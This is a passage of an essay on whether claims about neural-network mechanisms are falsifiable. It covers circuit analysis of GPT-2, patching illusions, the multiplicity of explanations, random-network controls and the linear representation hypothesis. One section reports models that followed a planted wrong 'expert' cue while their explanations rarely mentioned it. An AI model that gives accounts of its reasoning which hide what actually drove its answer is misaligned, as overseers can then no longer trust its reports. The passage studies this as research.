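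The claim that these 26 heads are all the model uses is therefore false, and Wang and colleagues said that their circuit had failed this test. These results do not refute the more modest claim that the heads produce most of the model's behaviour in ordinary sentences, in the way described. That claim also predicted a new kind of mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" between the two mentions of John, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the remark was about John. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

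### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues tried to locate the position signal more precisely. The signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second, so it might correspond to a single *direction*, a weighted combination of many activations. To look for such a direction, they used *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction until patching along it makes the model behave as if the names had swapped places.

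The toy network shows how this can go wrong. Its output is twice the second hidden unit plus the third. On an input of 3, the hidden units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. On an input of 7, they are (7, 0, 7) and the output is 7. Suppose someone patches from the second run into the first along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The patch adds 2 to each of these units, so that their sum is 7, as in the second run. The hidden units become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

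The first unit differs between the two inputs but has no connection to the output, while the second can affect the output but normally never changes. Patching either unit alone would have done nothing. Patching both changes the output because the patch uses the difference in the first unit to change the second. The patch therefore appears to show where the network stores its input, even though it works through a route the network does not otherwise use.

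Makelov and colleagues ran the search at two places in GPT-2 small, both between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads. One was the residual stream, which carries all the information available to the later heads at that point. The other was an ordinary layer of 3,072 units that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. The layer's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything later. The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher average logit.

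| What they patched | Ordinary layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

If the layer carried the position signal, patching all of it should have worked at least about as well as patching one direction. Instead, it slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, and the direction was close to the one that most affects where the name mover heads attend. The search had therefore found a genuine signal in the residual stream but a dormant route in the layer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about names.

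In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the search method, which several of them had helped develop. They argued that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

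The objection to the definition has some force. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since a different choice of axes for the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. But they had also argued that in a real model such a change would have to mix the activations of separate components. The comparison with the whole layer does not depend on the definition. Someone who only wants to change the model's answers can use the direction in the ordinary layer, but anyone who claims that the model normally sends the position signal through that layer has to explain why patching the whole layer does not change the answers in the same way.

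Later work treats this as a general problem with interventions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an altered activation *divergent* if it lies outside the range that the network naturally produces for the relevant class of inputs. Some divergence is harmless, but some activates hidden pathways that are inactive in normal use. Inferring the network's normal mechanism from a patch therefore relies on the auxiliary hypothesis that the patch did not activate such pathways. Researchers can check this hypothesis separately by comparing patched activations with natural ones. The circuit they find also depends on the settings they use to search for it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) compared circuits found for this task under different defensible settings, and half of all pairs shared no more than about 4 per cent of their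 connections.

### How many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual standards leave only one explanation when researchers can check every candidate. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Within the depth limit they set, they counted 56 algorithms that compute this function from simpler logic gates. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse.

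Méloux and colleagues then tried both strategies that researchers use on larger networks. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates that matched their activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

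The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Researchers run the algorithm on one input, but give one of its variables the value it takes on another input. They make the corresponding patch in the network and check whether the two outputs agree. The share of trials in which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

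The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

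These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two. A subset of the network that can compute the function alone also may not be what the whole network relies on. But the two algorithms with perfect matches are still a problem. Quine's two grammars were equivalent only in the sentences they allowed, whereas these two algorithms also match the network when researchers intervene on its internals.

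Williams and colleagues question whether to expect a single answer. Biologists describe a neuron firing as one step in a larger mechanism, and also as the result of ion channels opening and closing, without deciding which description is the true one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support prediction and intervention. This is a good reply to the worry that features come in different sizes, but it helps less with rival algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level and by the same standards.

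Many questions do not need a unique explanation. In *Position*, a paper on using machine learning for scientific discovery, McCormick (2026) calls a question about a mechanism *identified* if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. If all 85 circuits included a particular unit, researchers would know that every circuit needed it, even if they could not choose between the circuits. Méloux and colleagues allow that explanations may only need to be good enough for prediction and control. But someone who claims that the network computes "exclusive or" by one algorithm and not the other has to find an intervention for which the two algorithms would give different results.

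### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search originally allowed only linear translations between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Roughly, a linear translation can rotate the activations but not bend or fold them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions.

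1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in their proper order.
5. The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if one ignores rounding, the second almost certainly holds before training for the type of network used in language models. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

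Roughly, the theorem holds because the translation can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. The activations determine the input, so the translation can compute from them the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After an intervention, the translation back can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The network only needs to preserve its input and be able to produce the answers. Anderson used a similar freedom to make a propositional theory of mental imagery imitate a pictorial one.

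Sutter and colleagues used the same name task with Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. They tested an algorithm whose one inner variable records the order of the names. With flexible translations, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also matched trained models that were too small to do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these small models, because its fifth assumption excludes them.

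By Giere's rule, success with such a translation is a poor test, because it would be just as likely if the network did not use the algorithm. In Botha's terms, the claim that there is some translation on which the network runs the algorithm has no test implications beyond the five assumptions, so it cannot distinguish one algorithm for the task from another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem with older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out any computation. The theorem shows that requiring the right causal relations does not prevent this unless the translation is also limited, though philosophers had expected the causal requirement to be enough.

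The obvious limit is to allow only linear translations, to which the theorem does not apply. In one Pythia model, the accuracy of linear translations roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task during training, while the most flexible translations were nearly perfect from the start. But researchers who allow only linear translations are assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers may miss part of the mechanism if they allow only linear translations but can find whatever they look for if they allow any translation. Researchers had the same problem with probes and never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

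Another check is to try the translation on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. This check is worthwhile but not sufficient, because Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction had passed it on sentences with new names, objects and wording. It also helps to run the same search on a network with random weights, which would have raised doubts in both cases.

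### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, propose that researchers state their *identification assumptions*, the assumptions without which the data do not single out one causal account from its rivals. Economists already do this when they claim that one thing causes another. Under the proposal, a paper on a network's mechanisms would

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
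2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show what happens if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good score, such as the 87 per cent for the name circuit, as if it showed they had found the mechanism. They examined ten well-known papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Makelov and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so in part. The two exceptions were about how such scores can mislead.

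In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Again they found no section on identification assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers relied on scores in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders. This audit is much weaker than the first because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only a little better than chance about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions.

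Lin and Liu use the name circuit to show how to apply the proposal. They list three assumptions for it, and there is already some evidence about each.

| Assumption | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| The circuit includes every route by which the model does the task | Wang and colleagues' search for the worst sets of heads counts against it |
| Patching does not activate other routes | Backup heads take over when researchers disable the name movers, and Makelov and colleagues found a dormant route in a nearby layer |
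| The logit difference measures the behaviour that matters | The misleading patch cut it by 46.7 per cent but made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases |

The first row suggests that the audit was too severe. Wang and colleagues' paper contained a test that went against one of its assumptions, yet Lin and Liu recorded it as containing no test that could have done so. Wang and colleagues did not state plainly that their causal claim depended on that assumption, or what remained of the claim once the assumption had failed.

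Lin and Liu expect some researchers to object that they are engineers, not scientists of causes, and answer that such researchers need only avoid causal language. They also accept that authors might fill the new sections with empty phrases. Their fourth requirement helps reviewers notice this, because an author who writes "we assume that patching does not activate other routes" must also test that assumption or say what evidence would count against it. For a patch along a single direction, an obvious test is to patch the whole layer, which needs only one more experiment.

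## How well tests of neural network mechanisms hold up

A claim about a neural network can have precise test implications and still fail to meet Botha's other two conditions, on data and protection. Many of the methods researchers use give encouraging results even when the claim is false, and researchers have many ways to explain away discouraging ones.

### A complaint from 2020

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that much research on how networks work produced intuitions rather than tests. One of their examples was the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A map that highlights a cat's ears suggests that the network recognises cats by their ears. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random ones, and many saliency methods still produced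 nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. People notice edges too, so the maps looked right whether or not they showed anything about the network.

Their other example was research on single neurons. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a neuron that responded to whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers disabled it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

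Leavitt and Morcos showed how to improve a claim about feature-selective neurons in stages. The first version, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, is too vague to refute. The prediction that researchers will find some selective neurons is falsifiable, but finding them means little if nobody knows how many to expect by chance. A better prediction is that disabling them will reduce the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that disabling neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that disabling the more selective ones will reduce it more. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, and a result that would favour it.

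Six years later, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judged that research using interventions had come closer to this standard, with hypotheses that "range from weakly to moderately falsifiable". But changing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. A feature for refusing requests that researchers had found using chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

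They also rated four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none met all three standards. Attention maps met none. For falsifiability, sparse autoencoders got a "maybe", and only concept bottleneck models, which researchers build to make predictions using concepts that experts have labelled, got a clear "yes". These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the "maybe" for autoencoders fits the experiments on them.

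### Controls that could embarrass a claim

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result from a language model with random weights. A probe trained on its activations could predict, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in the sentence, and the probe could learn from those. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence about what a trained model has learned unless the probe does clearly better on that model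 than on one with random weights.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, training them on the Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a feature, they had another language model describe the text that activated it, then use the description to predict which words in other examples would activate it. Researchers often take a high score as a sign that the autoencoder has found something meaningful.

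In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models. In the largest model, scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. An ordinary random network responds fairly consistently to a given word, so an autoencoder can find features that stand for single words.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The usual score largely failed to detect this effect of training. It distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small, and an earlier study of single-layer networks had found a clear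 gap between the two.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has learned the right features, a partly random one should score much worse.

| What the score measures | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well the autoencoder reconstructs activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
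| How well descriptions of its features work | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features predict a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing features edits the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders still learned something. In one version, each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to the starting direction. The comparison therefore does not show that features from ordinary autoencoders are meaningless. But if a score hardly changes when researchers restrict learning this much, a high score is poor evidence that the features are the ones the model uses.

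Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in them. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

### Subtracting a matched control

A random network can show whether training made a difference, but not whether a trained network uses one particular piece of information. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed a more specific control. The researcher measures the effect of an intervention on the variable in question, then the effect of a matched intervention that she constructs in the same way but without information about that variable. The evidence for the claim is the difference:

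specificity = Δ(I<sub>C</sub>) − Δ(I<sub>0</sub>)

Here *C* is the variable, I<sub>C</sub> is the intervention on it, I<sub>0</sub> is the matched control, and Δ is the measured effect.

Eftekharizadeh tried this on language models that answered multiple-choice questions. A sentence before each question said that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, the models attributed them to the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases. A model might still use the cue internally while producing an explanation that doesn't mention it.

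One test examined whether a model's explanation of its answer used a cue that named a wrong option. Copying activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained the answer changed its predictions by 0.194. Copying them from a run whose cue named a different wrong option changed the predictions by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the cue had named.

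A second test looked for a direction in the activations that encoded which option the cue named. In Llama-3.2-3B, directions fitted to some questions accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation that changing the cue produced on other questions. Removing the direction shifted the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation by only 0.28 per cent as much as changing the cue did. This effect was reliably above zero and larger than the effect of removing a random direction with similar geometry.

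Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels showing which option each cue named and refitted the direction. Removing this scrambled direction produced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect. The rule set beforehand required good evidence that this share was below half, so the claim failed. If the share was 70 per cent, subtracting the scrambled direction's effect from the original effect leaves less than 0.1 per cent of the effect of changing the cue.

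This control may be too strict. The scrambled direction still comes from changes in activation that the cue caused, so removing it could remove some of the cue's real influence. The subtraction would then leave that influence out of the result. A random direction avoids this problem but matches the original less closely, so it makes sense to report both.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure. But Eftekharizadeh noted that the intervention might have had a larger effect than the controls in this model because it changed the activations more, about three times as much as the scrambled control and about twelve times as much as the random one.

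Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed test shows only that the claim is "not established", because the model might use the cue through a route nobody tested. That is right, but a failed test should still lower confidence in the claim somewhat, since a pass would have raised it.

### How the choice of analysis can protect a claim

Researchers also have to decide how to look for a mechanism. Mahale examined seven choices that arise in finding a circuit:

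- the objective used to search for important connections
- how to disable a connection
- which altered sentences supply the replacement activations
- the metric for judging the circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent auditors would file the same statement about a system. Mahale applied 15,840 combinations of analysis options, all taken from published implementations, to the task of choosing a name in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how many parts were involved.

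Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time, or 59.4 per cent when both used the same metric. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most, the statements still differed 27.1 per cent of the time. The two most common statements, that the early layers mattered most and that the late layers did, contradicted each other.

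Mahale thought the strongest objection was that different circuits might carry out the same computation, so that the auditors would only be describing one mechanism in different ways. To check this, Mahale compared which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

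This answers the objection that the circuits are interchangeable, but a researcher could still reasonably reject the smallest ones as too inaccurate, even if the settings that produced them were defensible. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were right about 51 per cent of the time, while the full model is almost always right. The remaining circuits might agree more often. The result also comes from one small model and one task. Even so, a researcher who reports one circuit from one set of choices has not shown that another set would support the same conclusion.

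A claim can also escape refutation when researchers are free to choose the metric or the method of disabling parts. Of Mahale's circuits, 47.9 per cent pointed to the early layers and 43.6 per cent to the late ones. Suppose a researcher predicts the late layers, picks a combination of metric and method at random, and tries another if the result is unfavourable. After three tries, the researcher has a 1 − 0.564³, or 82 per cent, chance of at least one favourable result. A rival who predicts the early layers and does the same has an 86 per cent chance. Both can cite published precedent for the settings they report.

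Unlike Emonds, who added an exception to his rule about moving phrases, neither researcher has added an exception to the claim. Their excuse is the unstated assumption that the metrics they abandoned were the wrong ones. Someone who really believes this can say what is wrong with a metric and stop using it even when it gives favourable results.

### The claim that concepts are directions

In some language models, the numbers that stand for "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same way as those for "man" and "woman". Moving a fixed distance in one direction therefore turns a male word into its female counterpart. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that networks represent concepts in general as directions like this. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 596 of them from 2024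 and 2025. Many relied on the hypothesis to justify methods such as sparse autoencoders, which treat activations as sums of directions.

In 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Researchers have reported several counterexamples to the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and three other language models represent numbers as a spiral when they add. A simpler type of network represents positions in a sequence in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding form of the strong version "almost certainly false" for the usual type of language model, though it finds good evidence that some features are approximately linear.

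Counterexamples such as the days of the week do not refute the weak version, which says only that some features are directions, because a defender can always reply that it was about other features. Read literally, it is an existence claim like "There are white ravens". Researchers who cite it as a reason to use linear methods on a feature that nobody has checked are making a mistake, because it does not imply that this particular feature is a direction.

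Replacing "all" with "some" in the hypothesis gave researchers nothing new to test, but other revisions led to new predictions. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues found that models tend to represent a relation linearly if the things it connects often appear together in the training data. Countries appear with their capitals more often than companies appear with their chief executives. This finding explains some exceptions and predicts which other relations will be linear.

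In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues rescued the hypothesis that neural networks represent features linearly by redefining the feature they tested. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99 per cent accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The second probe could have failed too, so this was a real test. But if researchers may keep redefining a feature until a linear probe succeeds, their tests have little chance of refuting the hypothesis.

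The circle of weekdays could similarly be described as two features, the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle, each represented as a direction. This claim would be independently testable if it meant that the network uses the two positions separately, because researchers could change one without changing the other. If it meant only that a point on a circle has two coordinates, it would be true whatever the network did.

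Lee and colleagues propose a stricter form of the hypothesis for one feature at a time. A researcher must specify the model, the place in it, the feature *f*, the data and an acceptable error ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights *W* and constant *b* satisfy

average error of W·h(x) + b as a prediction of f(x) ≤ ε

where *h(x)* is the activation on input *x*. A claim that the model also *uses* the feature needs a further test by intervention. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two further questions, whether a model stores features linearly and whether they can be read out linearly.

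The stricter form is falsifiable once someone has chosen ε, but it is very narrow. Refuting it for weekdays in one layer of Mistral 7B gives no evidence about any other feature. Someone who wants a general hypothesis still has to say in advance which features will be linear, as Merullo and colleagues tried to do.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers can limit their freedom by deciding beforehand what would count as failure. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets match. The explanation was the network's own weights, slightly simplified, with each part labelled by what it does. McCann compared it with the original network and with four others that were trained from different starting points and shared only the original's input and output weights.

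| What had to match | Threshold | Same network | Other networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour (divergence between predictions) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three of four passed |
| Weights (mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Effects of altering parts (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Effects of disabling parts (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as above |

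The explanation missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported a miss without relaxing the threshold. The measure could clearly detect a bad match, since the divergence became almost a thousand times as large when McCann deliberately damaged the part of the network that indicates how deeply brackets are nested.

The three passes in the third column are trivial, as McCann acknowledges. The weights matched because the explanation was made from them. For the correlations, McCann had planned to use the network's gradients to predict the effect of altering each part. In five networks, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann then switched to a method that, by a mathematical theorem, gives the measured effect apart from small numerical errors, so the test could no longer fail. The correlation rose above 0.999. Researchers therefore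 need to choose the method, as well as the threshold, in advance.

The comparisons with other networks were real tests, and most of them failed. An explanation of one network did not reliably predict which parts mattered in another that behaved almost identically. McCann also searched more thoroughly for a way to line up the networks, but this did not bring the weights of any pair within the threshold. The smallest error was still more than 260 times the threshold.

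McCann then proposed that the networks represent the same information in rotated coordinates. An autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann rotated the activations to line up, the autoencoder accounted for about 98 or 99 per cent of their variation. Similar corrections worked on nine Pythia models, which were not the source of McCann's idea.

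McCann also ran a control using random noise with the same average and correlations as the real activations. In the bracket network, this noise scored 94 to 98 per cent, so the autoencoder's high scores after rotation are weak evidence that the networks have the same features. A more direct comparison measured whether each feature was active on the same inputs in both networks. After rotation, the average correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.74, so the features seem to correspond only in part.

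### Whether exploratory work needs to be falsifiable

Someone had to notice that a neuron responded to sentiment before anyone could test whether the network used that neuron. Even Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step". In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that new sciences often begin with something existing tools cannot explain, and that engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. They compare research on the mechanisms inside networks to biology, and hope that a more mathematical theory, comparable to physics, will develop alongside it and make falsifiable, quantitative predictions.

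This is a good defence of exploration, and Popper had said much the same about early atomism. But a researcher cannot count what she finds by exploring as a test. Eftekharizadeh separated exploration from testing by dividing the questions into groups, using some to develop and choose the methods and analysing the last group only once. For Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction for the cue had an effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to choose the methods, reliably above zero. On the final group the effect was −0.0006, indistinguishable from zero, so a researcher who had stopped at the earlier stage would have reported an effect that did not replicate.

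Researchers who study networks can easily test a claim on different data from those that suggested it, because they can nearly always produce new inputs, whereas researchers who study the evolution of language cannot produce more fossil skulls. Network researchers therefore have little excuse for leaving an exploratory claim untested once other people start to rely on it, as hundreds of papers now do on the linear representation hypothesis.
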